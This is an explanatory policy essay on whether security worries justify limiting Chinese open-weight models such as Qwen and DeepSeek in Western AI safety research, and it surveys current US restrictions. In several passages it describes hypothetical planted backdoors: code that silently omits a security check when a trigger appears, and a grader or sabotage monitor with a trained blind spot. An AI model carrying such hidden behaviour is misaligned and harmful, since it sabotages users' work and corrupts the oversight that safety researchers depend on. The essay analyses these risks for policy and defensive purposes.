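# Whether security concerns justify limiting Chinese open-weight models in Western AI safety research

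## Open weights, planted backdoors and what a limit on research could mean

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes its weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, for anyone to download. Chinese companies publish many of the most capable open-weight models, and Western researchers use these for much of their work on AI safety, the study of how AI systems fail, deceive or escape human control and how to prevent it. The developers usually keep their training data and code private, so outsiders cannot fully check what the companies trained into the weights. Some people want to restrict the use of these models for that reason. Others argue that safety research would lose more than it gained.

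Most of the argument concerns two model families, which *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) profiles alongside Moonshot AI's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM. One of the two, Qwen, comes from Alibaba Cloud, a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Its third generation, Qwen3, was released in April 2025 under a permissive licence. The eight Qwen3 language models range from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, and the small ones run on a single graphics card. In November 2026, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reported that Alibaba had since released the latest version of its flagship model without publishing its weights.

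DeepSeek is a private start-up in Hangzhou that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. It became widely known in January 2025 with R1, a model of 671 billion parameters that works through a problem step by step before it answers. DeepSeek also released smaller models with R1, which it made by training existing Qwen models and Meta's Llama models to imitate R1.

### What a download contains

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines weights as numerical parameters that a model learns during training. To run a model, a program cuts the user's text into short pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers, and multiplies those lists by the weights, layer after layer. The result is a probability for every piece of text that could come next. The program picks a piece, adds it to the text and starts again. At two bytes per parameter, the largest Qwen3 model is a set of files of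 about 470 gigabytes, nearly all of it weights.

Such a file cannot open a network connection. Another program has to load it and do the arithmetic, and that program (usually open-source software that neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek controls) determines where the output goes. Nathan Lambert, who helps build the OLMo family of open models, points out in Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* (2025) that weights alone cannot reveal anything to the people who made them.

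Model weights are only numbers and cannot act by themselves, but running a downloaded model can still be risky in two ways. First, the download often contains program files next to the weights, and those can do whatever any program can do. Python's pickle, an older format for storing weights, can also carry commands inside the weight file. A careful user reads the code and chooses a format that holds only numbers. Second, in agentic use, the researcher connects the model to tools so that it can execute code, edit files or browse the web. The surrounding software then turns the model's output into actions, which could include sending a file to a stranger.

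DeepSeek's hosted services, its app and its application programming interface (API, a channel through which other software sends requests), send every question to computers that DeepSeek runs. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that the company controls the user's data, that the data may physically travel to China, and that the Chinese government may gain access to it there. They judge that running the model locally or on a trusted cloud provider reduces this risk significantly. In July 2026, Semafor reported that Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology, went further, arguing that safety depends on who "owns and operates" the server and has little to do with who made the model.

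Public debate often conflates the two cases. When the US Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies, most of the reasons reported in CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* concerned data on servers in China and the personal information that the service collects. Those reasons do not apply to a laboratory that runs the downloaded weights on its own machines. However, the department also warned that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*. Sacks's argument does not address that concern, since a harmful behaviour trained into the weights would be present on any server that ran them.

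### Planted backdoors, triggers and sabotage

Suppose a developer trains an open-weight coding model to leave out one security check whenever a request names a certain company, and to write sound code otherwise. A programmer at that company asks for a login page. The page works and looks right, but an attacker who knows which check is missing can get in.

The behaviour the developer trained in is a planted backdoor, and the company's name is its trigger. A trigger could also be a phrase, a date or a kind of situation. The weakened code is sabotage, meaning output or action that damages the user's work while looking like ordinary behaviour or an honest mistake. Sabotage does not need a trigger, because a model could do slightly bad work all the time, but testers would then have many more chances to notice.

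The example doesn't require a connection to the developer, since the damage happens after the programmer copies the code out and uses it. Lambert thinks companies that refuse Chinese weights are actually worried about the outputs, and his technical example is code with hidden security holes. He adds that the worry becomes more immediate once a model executes code on the company's own machines. A safety laboratory might face a similar problem when it uses one model to grade another's answers, as researchers often do. A grader with a backdoor could be lenient whenever a particular developer's name came up. The result would be a wrong finding in a published paper, with no intrusion to detect.

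A planted backdoor also differs from the political slant that anyone can find in these models by asking. Willison (2025), in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, a short commentary on Lambert's post, notes that Qwen 3 has fixed opinions about the status of Taiwan. Training certainly produced those opinions, but they are not hidden. Researchers have run separate experiments on whether a developer could hide something worse and how a user might find it. Meinhardt and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that there was no verified evidence of deliberate backdoors in advanced AI systems.

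### Why reading the weights does not settle the matter

Anyone can open a weight file and read every number in it, but the numbers have no labels. Training starts with more or less random values and adjusts them slightly after each batch of text to improve the model's predictions. What the model learns about one company's name is spread across many weights that also serve other purposes. No part of the file corresponds to a particular training document, let alone to an instruction from the developer's management.

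*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the model's internal calculations and the freedom to train it further. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's internal test results. Someone who downloads Qwen gets full white-box access, but the only outside-the-box material they get is what Alibaba chose to put in a technical report. Black-box testing does not make up for the missing material, because there are too many possible inputs to try, and Casper and colleagues cite work showing that black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors. In the example above, a tester who never typed the company's name would see nothing wrong.

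Willison calls the closed training data the root problem, because nobody can conclusively rule out from the weights alone that a model adds backdoors to the code it writes. That seems right, although publishing the data would not fully solve the problem. Readers would still have to trust that the published set was complete, or repeat a very expensive training run and compare the results. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges that training cannot be repeated from the weights without the datasets and training code.

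Intent is even harder to establish. If a tester finds that the code gets worse when the company's name appears, the developer may have arranged it. But the name may also have happened to appear alongside bad code in the training text, or a third party may have planted such text on web pages where the developer collected its data. Any of these could produce the same weights.

None of this is unique to China. *Instella* (2025), which presents a small model with published data and training code, describes both Meta's Llama and Qwen as open-weight families and contrasts them with fully transparent models. People single out the Chinese models because of who might have pressured the developer, and the weights contain no evidence for or against such pressure.

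### Why safety researchers need weights at all

Much safety research does not need model weights. Anyone can use a hosted service to test how a model responds to dangerous or misleading requests. CSET examined more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that require the weights, and more than 130 that used closed models, and sorted the uses into eight kinds. Five were possible only with weights. Prompting, which means any study of inputs and outputs, did not require them. The remaining two, fine-tuning a model and examining its internals, matter most to safety research. They mostly required weights, because the companies that sell access to closed models allow only very limited forms of either.

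Examining internals means reading activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer produces while the model processes a text. A researcher might record the activations while a model gives honest and dishonest answers, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. If the probe works on new cases, it may detect a lie that a reader could not detect from the text alone. Researchers cannot record activations through a service that returns only text. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) rates closed models as insufficient for this kind of work and open-weight models as sufficient only sometimes, because some questions about why a mechanism exists also require the training data.

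Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Safety researchers use it to bring out a model's dormant harmful abilities, which Casper and colleagues list as one of the advantages of white-box access. They also use it to plant a known fault in a model, such as a backdoor, to test whether a detection method finds it.

Weights also let other people repeat an experiment on an unchanged model. Companies update hosted models, not always with notice, and eventually withdraw them. Michaelov and colleagues describe a test of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could identify prime numbers, in which scores shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available, so nobody can repeat the test on them. A downloaded model stays the same as long as someone keeps a copy, but researchers also need a record of the hardware and software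 settings, which can change the results.

These are all reasons to need an open-weight model, but they are reasons to need a Chinese one only if no non-Chinese open-weight model would work for the experiment.

### What "limiting" could mean

People who argue about limiting Chinese models in research may mean different measures. The broadest would be a law that bans anyone in a country from downloading them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks such a ban could conflict with the constitutional protection of speech in the United States because the files are freely available online, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* (2026). A government can more easily restrict its own agencies and contractors. An order like the one against DeepSeek does not apply to a university group using its own money and machines, but a rule for everyone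 who performs a federal contract might.

Funders and universities can attach conditions to grants, computers and networks without any new law, and the effect of those conditions depends heavily on their exact wording. In November 2026 the chairmen of two US House committees proposed that federal cybersecurity grants not be spent on purchasing Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. If a research funder copied that wording, a doctoral student who had downloaded Qwen3 for free could probably continue her project, because she had not purchased the model. If the funder prohibited "use" instead, she would have to stop.

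A laboratory can also make a rule for its own staff. Lambert says many companies do not allow Qwen or DeepSeek in their products, even when the models run on the companies' own hardware, but some of them encourage employees to experiment with the same models. He says this is based on what he hears in the industry, and that public evidence of companies not doing something is hard to find.

Norms among researchers are weaker but can still change what people do. Michaelov and colleagues mention one that already concerns the choice of model. ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review system for language technology research, advises reviewers not to ask authors for comparisons with closed models. Under a similar norm for Chinese open-weight models, authors might be expected to explain why they chose one or to repeat the main result on a substitute.

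Any of these bodies could restrict only some uses. A rule might forbid agentic use on a laboratory's main systems but permit offline interpretability, in which researchers study a model's internal computations on a machine where it has no tools or network access. It might require isolation, so that the model can reach only what the experiment needs. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened* reported in 2025 that the need for research exceptions complicated the effort in Congress to ban DeepSeek on government computers.

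### The comparison

Whether security concerns justify a limit depends on how the residual risk compares with the research that the limit would cost. Residual risk is the risk that remains after a laboratory has applied the checks and precautions available to it. For a planted backdoor, one can break it into parts:

residual risk = P(planted) × P(missed, if planted) × P(triggered, if missed) × expected damage

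The first factor is the probability that the developer planted a backdoor, the second that the laboratory's checks miss it, and the third that the trigger comes up during the work. The last term is the expected damage that isolation would not prevent. Nobody has measured the first probability, and the formula will not produce a trustworthy number, but it helps show where people disagree. Someone who thinks a planted backdoor quite likely may still see little danger in an experiment on a disconnected machine, because the expected damage there is small, while someone who thinks it unlikely may still refuse to let the model write code for the laboratory's own servers.

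A limit would harm research only where researchers could not switch to a substitute model without abandoning, delaying or weakening their experiments. The substitute also carries some risk, since its developer has usually not published the training data either, so the security gain from a limit is the difference between the two models' risks. Both the harm and the gain depend on the experiment and the kind of limit. For example, a law against all downloads would stop a student from reading the activations of a small Qwen model on an offline computer, but a rule against agentic use would not affect her.

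## The case for limiting Chinese models, and the limits now in force

Two committees of the US House of Representatives published a long argument for limits on 20 November 2026, after seven months studying why American companies build on Chinese open weights. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) lists the topics they investigated, including where the models come from, what data went into them and whether American buyers have a cheap and capable alternative. The committees questioned Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees also relied on classified briefings, so outsiders can check only part of the evidence.

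The investigation was about businesses and public bodies, so applying its argument to AI safety research takes a few more steps, mostly inference.

### Huawei, DJI and models that change their names

In the text released by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen of the two committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, begin with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment. The House intelligence committee warned in 2012 that the companies' equipment threatened American networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen tell a similar story about the Chinese drone maker DJI. Police departments, farmers and power companies were already using its drones widely when the federal government restricted new foreign-made models in December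 2025.

The lesson of both stories, as the chairmen tell them, is that a cheap product spreads while officials are still debating it, and removing it keeps getting more expensive. Neither story depends on anyone finding a backdoor. A government that waits for proof may hardly be able to afford to act on it when it comes.

The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove than radio equipment, because anyone can download a model once, alter it, rename it and build it into another product. The product keeps behaviour that the original developer trained into the model, but its label need not mention that developer. For example, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, Cursor's developer, Anysphere, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The company has since told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical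 risk".

Some models used in research are also hybrids of this kind. When DeepSeek trained Meta's Llama to imitate R1, it produced a model with an American base and Chinese training on top. An American group that fine-tunes Qwen produces a model with a Chinese base and American training. A laboratory that banned Qwen and DeepSeek by name would miss many models derived from them. To ban those too, it would need a reliable record of which models each one was derived from.

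Even the total amount of use is uncertain. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), a column about the House report, cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. In August 2026, 60% of OpenRouter's American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. These figures don't include copies that people run on their own machines, as safety researchers often would.

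### What the committees found and what they want

The committees present five findings:

1. Chinese open weights are already in wide use across the American economy, and much of that use is hard to track.
2. Companies choose them for cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and the United States has no open-weight competitor at the same price and quality.
3. Much of the apparent Chinese progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms help to supply the training data.
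4. China distributes open weights as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and has started to collect the money.
5. The risks grow as the models improve, and ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in their behaviour and security.

Only the last of these is about what a model might do to the person running it. The others concern market share, copying and dependence. They may be good reasons for an industrial policy, but a laboratory can't use them to judge whether a copy of Qwen3 on its own server is dangerous.

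The chairmen also describe harm from other people's use of the models. Over several days in late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The committee also points to the newest model from Zhipu (Z.ai), which an American AI developer found could build complete cyber exploits without human help. Anyone can strip the safeguards from such a model with computing that costs a few thousand dollars. This is a serious problem, but limiting the use of these models in safety research would do little about it, because the attacker would still have the weights.

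The committees make twelve recommendations in five groups. They want to build an American alternative, find out which models are running where, share threat information, punish illicit copying, and set lasting rules with allies. For the first aim, Mint reports, they propose a national open-weight initiative with public computing power and lawful access to American frontier models for training. According to Yeni Şafak, the proposed bans would apply to government systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The committees would also extend existing federal restrictions beyond DeepSeek.

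### Why the developer's country matters

The Huawei and DJI cases don't explain why a Chinese AI company would plant a backdoor in its own product when discovery could ruin the company. People who favour limits usually answer that the company might have no choice, because Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work.

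When the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek, it said Chinese law gives the state's cyber and intelligence bodies extensive authority to access private companies' infrastructure, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the order. Moolenaar and Garbarino write that the developers increasingly "answer to Beijing", and devote an annex to Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force of China's military.

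An official with access to DeepSeek's servers can read what users typed, but getting a backdoor into published weights would require the company's cooperation. The official would have to persuade or compel it to change its training, hide the change from outsiders and perhaps from most of its own staff, and then release the model. A duty to cooperate with intelligence work seems broad enough to cover such a request, but as of December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues knew of no verified case of this happening.

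Supporters of limits can reply that this absence of cases is weak reassurance. If ordinary evaluations may miss a backdoor, as the House committees say, a few well-hidden backdoors could exist without being noticed. On this view, users have to judge the supplier, because nobody can certify from the weights alone that a model has no backdoor. A strategic rival state could put pressure on this supplier, and users may be able to get a similar model elsewhere, so supporters can argue that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to use the Chinese model.

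That is a reasonable way to treat suppliers of power grid equipment. Uren finds the House report "a bit handwavy" about the specific risks and suspects that any AI system has security problems that are hard to detect. His point concerns one term in the residual risk formula, the probability that checks miss a backdoor, which may well be similar for Qwen and Llama. The restrictive view depends on the probability that the developer planted one. Chinese law raises that probability, but nobody knows by how much, because the law shows only what officials could demand and isn't evidence of what they have demanded.

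### From Airbnb to a safety laboratory

Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support. There are at least three reasons to think a backdoor could do more damage in a safety laboratory, which uses the models for very different work. All three are inferences from the nature of that work, and the House committees' case studies do not provide evidence for them.

The first concern is that a compromised model could distort research results. AI companies use safety research to decide how to guard their most advanced models, including which method to use to monitor an AI agent that writes code. Suppose a team tests whether one model can catch another's sabotage, and uses a Qwen model as the monitor. If that monitor had a trained blind spot, the team might report that the method catches nearly everything, or report that it catches almost nothing and abandon a method that works. Companies that never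 ran a Chinese model themselves could then rely on either mistaken result.

Replication would normally catch a mistake like this, but it can fail when many groups use the same few model families. A second team that repeated the experiment on the same Qwen model would get the same wrong answer, which would look like confirmation. Replicating it on a model from an unrelated developer would be a much better check.

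The second reason is that a laboratory's machines may hold sensitive material, such as prompts that defeat a commercial model's safeguards, unpublished descriptions of its weaknesses, or passwords for testing an unreleased system. Foreign intelligence services would probably find this more interesting than ordinary users' data. The concern applies mainly to agentic use, since a model that only produces text on a disconnected machine cannot send the material to anyone.

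The third is motive. A government that hoped to overtake American AI companies might gain from slowing or misleading the people who work on protecting those companies' models. This is the most speculative of the three, because a developer that wanted to target safety researchers would have to guess before release what experiments they would run, and would risk exposure by people whose job is to look for hidden behaviour in models.

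The Huawei and DJI precedents seem weaker for research than for business. A rural phone company had to climb its towers to remove the old equipment. A research group can switch to another model for its next project, though it may lose time and comparability with earlier results, and it cannot remove findings that others have already cited.

### The limits in force

Current US rules concern DeepSeek much more than Qwen, and governments and their contractors much more than independent researchers. The table covers the main federal rules and one pending bill.

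| Measure | Whom it binds | Weights run locally | Research or testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS order, July 2026 | Civilian agencies, and contractors in their work for them | Probably covered | No general exception; agencies apply case by case |
| 2026 defence act, section 1532 | Defence Department, and contractors in their work for it | Covered if DeepSeek or High-Flyer developed the model | Waivers for scientific research and for national security testing |
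| 2026 defence act, section 6604 | Intelligence community systems | Doubtful, because the definition refers to an application or service | Standards must allow research exceptions |
| No Adversarial AI Act (bill) | Federal executive agencies | Would depend on an official list of developers | Exceptions for research, evaluation and testing |

IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the DHS order on DeepSeek, dated 24 July 2026, became public only on 19 October, the day before it appeared in the Federal Register under docket DHS-2026-0628. CyberScoop dates the secretary's letter 26 June, which conflicts with the other accounts. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they have, along with other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations".

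That phrase suggests that DHS meant more than the DeepSeek app. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) that the order identifies DeepSeek's free open-source models as a source of threats. A downloaded copy of R1 on an agency's server would therefore probably fall under the order even with no connection to China, and so would an American coding assistant built on R1. Qwen3 would not fall under it, but the small Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained to imitate R1 probably would, since DeepSeek released them as its own.

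An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek model can request an exception. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), it must give a reason, such as a mission-critical function, and describe how it will reduce the risk by other means. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then decides. Agencies had 60 days from the order's issuance to apply. If the count starts on 24 July, the window closed on 22 September, about four weeks before the order became public, although Bot Mutiny points out that the notice does not explain how to count the days. The order could affect CAISI, the government body at the National Institute of Standards and Technology that tests Chinese models. CAISI belongs to a civilian department, so on a plain reading it would need an exception to test DeepSeek's weights on its own systems.

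The order has less force outside government, except on contractors. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that it does not ban private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek. In Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), the law firm Wiley explains that contractors with the relevant clause in their contracts must look for any DeepSeek product they supplied to the government or used while doing the work, and report it within three business days of finding it. Subcontractors' products count as well.

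A safety organisation that evaluates models for a civilian agency under such a contract could not use R1 for that work, though it could presumably use R1 in a separate, privately funded project. Federal research grants generally follow different rules from procurement contracts, so the clause would not ordinarily apply to a university group funded by grants.

### Defence and intelligence rules

The 2026 defence authorisation act, which Congress passed in December 2025, has a clearer exception for research. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, available in full in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, requires the Secretary of Defense to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices. The term means any AI that DeepSeek or its parent fund High-Flyer developed, and AI from organisations that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports,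 or in which it holds at least 20%. The definition doesn't distinguish between hosted services and downloaded weights, so it covers local copies.

Contractors may not use covered AI in performing a contract with the department. The secretary can waive either prohibition, case by case, for "scientifically valid research", a term taken from a 2002 education law. He can also grant waivers for evaluation, training, testing or other analysis, but only when it is necessary for national security. He must also take whatever steps he thinks necessary to reduce the risk. An interpretability study of R1 under a defence contract could probably qualify as scientific research, though the researchers would have to wait for a decision from the top of the department.

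For other Chinese developers, the section only requires the secretary to consider guidance against companies that he judges to be a national security risk. Contractors are barred from using those companies' models only if he issues it. The guidance could presumably cover Moonshot AI and Z.ai, since they are based in China, but unless it does, the section does not stop a defence contractor from using Kimi or GLM. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises the section as a ban that also covers systems from China and other listed countries, which is broader than the text.

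Section 6604 of the same act requires the Director of National Intelligence to write standards for intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek. The text in AGORA defines the target as "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service". A file of weights is not an application or a service in the ordinary sense, although officials could read the words more broadly. The standards must include exceptions for research activities and national security purposes, and measures to reduce the risk when someone uses an exception.

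The Department of War (also officially the Defense Department) and the Director of National Intelligence have since issued removal orders under the supply-chain law that DHS used. According to Crowell & Moring, these orders cover fewer products than the civilian order and give no details of the reasons. Officials had already restricted DeepSeek without any of this legislation. NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems* reports that the Pentagon's information systems agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, and that the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department barred it from government devices.

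### States, universities and other governments

Several states restricted DeepSeek in early 2025, including Texas, New York and Virginia. Virginia's order could apply to some university researchers. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* describes a ban on using DeepSeek on state-owned devices and networks, which binds executive offices and agencies. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the order also bars contractors from downloading or using DeepSeek's AI on state equipment, and bars everyone from doing so over a wireless network that the state owns, operates or maintains.

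The word "download" in the order could cover a file of weights as well as a phone app. If a public university counts as a state agency, or its wireless network as a state network, a student who downloaded R1 over the campus connection might break the rule, even if she then ran it offline on her own laptop. The order would not stop her from downloading Qwen3, because it names only DeepSeek. Bills introduced in Georgia and Kansas at about the same time would also have kept other Chinese AI models off state-issued devices.

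South Korea's rules more closely match the original concern about data. The Korea Times reports that in February 2025 the country's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked access to the DeepSeek service on government computers because they were concerned about data collection and leaks. The block stops officials from typing secrets into the service on those computers, but it doesn't affect a South Korean laboratory that has already downloaded the weights.

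### Proposals that would reach Qwen

The pending measures would affect safety research more than the current ones, because they cover Chinese developers in general. The oldest is the No Adversarial AI Act, which senators Rick Scott and Gary Peters announced in June 2025 with members of the House committee on China. Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* explains that the bill would have a federal council publish a list of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and would restrict agencies' use of anything on the list.

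The bill is less strict than its title suggests. Agencies must "consider for exclusion and removal" the AI of listed companies, according to the copy from the Office of Sen. Rick Scott. An agency head could approve an exception for scientifically valid research by notifying the White House budget office and Congress in writing. The House version on Congress.wiki has another exception, for "evaluation, training, testing, or analysis", which, unlike the defence act's, does not require the work to be necessary for national security. This exception would protect most of the safety work an agency might do. PolicySoup's *S. 2177 (119th) Legislative Design* lists the Senate bill as in committee.

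Congress is also considering a less restrictive approach that would let researchers keep using Chinese models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

The House committees' proposal on federal contracts would have the largest effect if Congress adopted it. Mint reports that it would ban "PRC-developed AI models" in federal information systems and in carrying out federal contracts. A contractor that studies hidden behaviour in Qwen3 for an agency would need an exception or a substitute model. How much this would harm research depends almost entirely on whether the drafters copy the research waivers in the defence act and the No Adversarial AI Act.

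### Most official reasons concern the app and the servers

DHS gave roughly six reasons for its order. Four concern the hosted service or the app: the servers in China, the personal information collected through accounts, the sensitive data that users may send to China in prompts, and critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. These four do not apply to someone who runs the weights on a separate machine. CyberScoop notes that some of the privacy concerns could also apply to American models.

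The other two reasons concern the models themselves. According to MeriTalk, DHS warned that the models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content. Users can test for that, at least in part, and every language model has the same problem to some degree. DHS also warned of malware and other vulnerabilities in the models, which is the only one of its reasons that might include a planted backdoor. IBTimes UK reports that DHS supported this warning by citing research on vulnerabilities in the iPhone app, which is separate software from the weights. An insecure app is some evidence of careless engineering, but very little evidence of what DeepSeek trained into R1.

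Virginia's stated reasons are similarly mixed. According to Digital Policy Alert, they include Chinese government access to user data, the app's unencrypted transmissions, and how easily people can persuade the model to ignore its safeguards. The last weakness is in the weights themselves, and it is often the reason safety researchers study a model.

So the civilian order probably covers local weights for reasons that mostly do not apply to them. This is defensible in practice, because an agency with thousands of employees can check whether the name DeepSeek appears on its systems much more easily than whether each copy is offline, unmodified and in safe hands. A simple rule also leaves less room for mistakes. But a small laboratory with one disconnected server can check those things, and should not treat the order as evidence that the weights themselves are dangerous.

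The same caution applies to another official document cited against Chinese models. On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They say the companies bought access through resellers to get around regional restrictions and spread their requests over many routes to avoid detection.

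If the accusation is right, American AI companies are the victims. The agencies mainly recommend that these companies detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers that suspected copiers receive, and share information with each other. Someone might refuse to use Qwen because they object to how Alibaba trained it, and a funder might reasonably agree, but that objection is not a security concern about running the model.

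The advisory does bear on research in a smaller way. A scientist who finds the same odd behaviour in Qwen and Claude might conclude that language models develop it independently. But if Alibaba trained Qwen on Claude's answers, the behaviour may have come from Claude, and the scientist would need to test a less closely related model to tell the difference.

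## The case for continuing to use them

Most of the current arguments against restrictions come from a dispute that also began with an accusation of distillation. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later. The 2.8-trillion-parameter model scored near the best American models at a much lower price. US officials said Moonshot had trained it on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied this, and Nathan Lambert, quoted in Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), thought the timing made it unlikely that Fable 5 had contributed. The Trump administration considered sanctions and trade bans against Chinese open weights but backed off for the time being after Silicon Valley objected, according to New York Times reporting relayed in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House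 bans*.

Most objectors were defending start-ups, customers and competition. Few discussed planted backdoors, so their arguments need some adapting before they apply to a safety laboratory.

### The letter of 24 July and the money on both sides

On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies published an open letter defending open weights. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI added their names over the weekend, although both offer mostly closed models. The list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Most are businesses, including Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, but the non-profit research group EleutherAI also signed.

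The signatories argue that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", while a broad community can examine open ones, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards. They admit that a developer loses control of weights after release and that altered copies are hard to trace. But the letter never mentions China or backdoors, so someone could agree with most of it and still oppose using Qwen in American laboratories. As Just Security's article points out, the administration did not object to open weights from American companies.

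Many signatories would lose money from a ban. Nvidia sells chips, and people who run downloaded weights need them. Unlike Google and Amazon, these buyers have no chips of their own design to use instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* (2026). Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their services, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Replit builds coding products on other companies' models, and its president told Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

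OpenAI seems to be on both sides. It signed the letter, but The Decoder relays a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. Palazzolo and Efrati also report in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington*, citing unnamed sources, that the two companies were raising alarms about these models. Both companies earn their revenue from closed models and are preparing to go public, and cheap Chinese models put pressure on their prices.

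Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the accusation in a post Anthropic published on 27 July, writing that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. It wants controls on chip exports, action against distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, had already called the campaign against distillation regulatory capture, meaning a company's use of regulation to shut out competitors. He thinks the measures Anthropic wants would effectively ban nearly all Chinese open weights in the United States. Both could be right, since a government could reject a ban on open weights as a category and still exclude most Chinese developers one by one.

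In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow. He includes academics, for whom he says open models are "a lifeline". Self-interest doesn't make anyone's argument wrong, but it does make a long list of signatures poor evidence about security.

### What Lambert wants for researchers

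Lambert comes closer than the companies to describing what a laboratory would lose. In August 2025 he launched a campaign for American open models with Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, which describes open weights and data as central to recent AI research. One example is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a way of training models on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers had done most of this work on Qwen because it was strong at mathematics and code. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, said that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

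But Lambert does not want researchers to depend on Chinese models indefinitely. He lists worries about backdoors and insecure generated code among the reasons the United States needs better open models of its own. He thinks researchers should keep using the Chinese models while others build replacements good enough that researchers would choose to switch. Part of his case therefore weakens as good substitutes appear.

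### American models have undisclosed training data too

A group that drops Qwen because nobody can prove it has no backdoors will usually have the same problem with the replacement. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, says in Stanford HAI's *Open weight models aren't enough* that both American and Chinese laboratories let people answer "Can I run this?" but are nowhere close to letting them answer "Can I trust this?". If nobody can certify any of these models, a rule against only the Chinese ones looks arbitrary.

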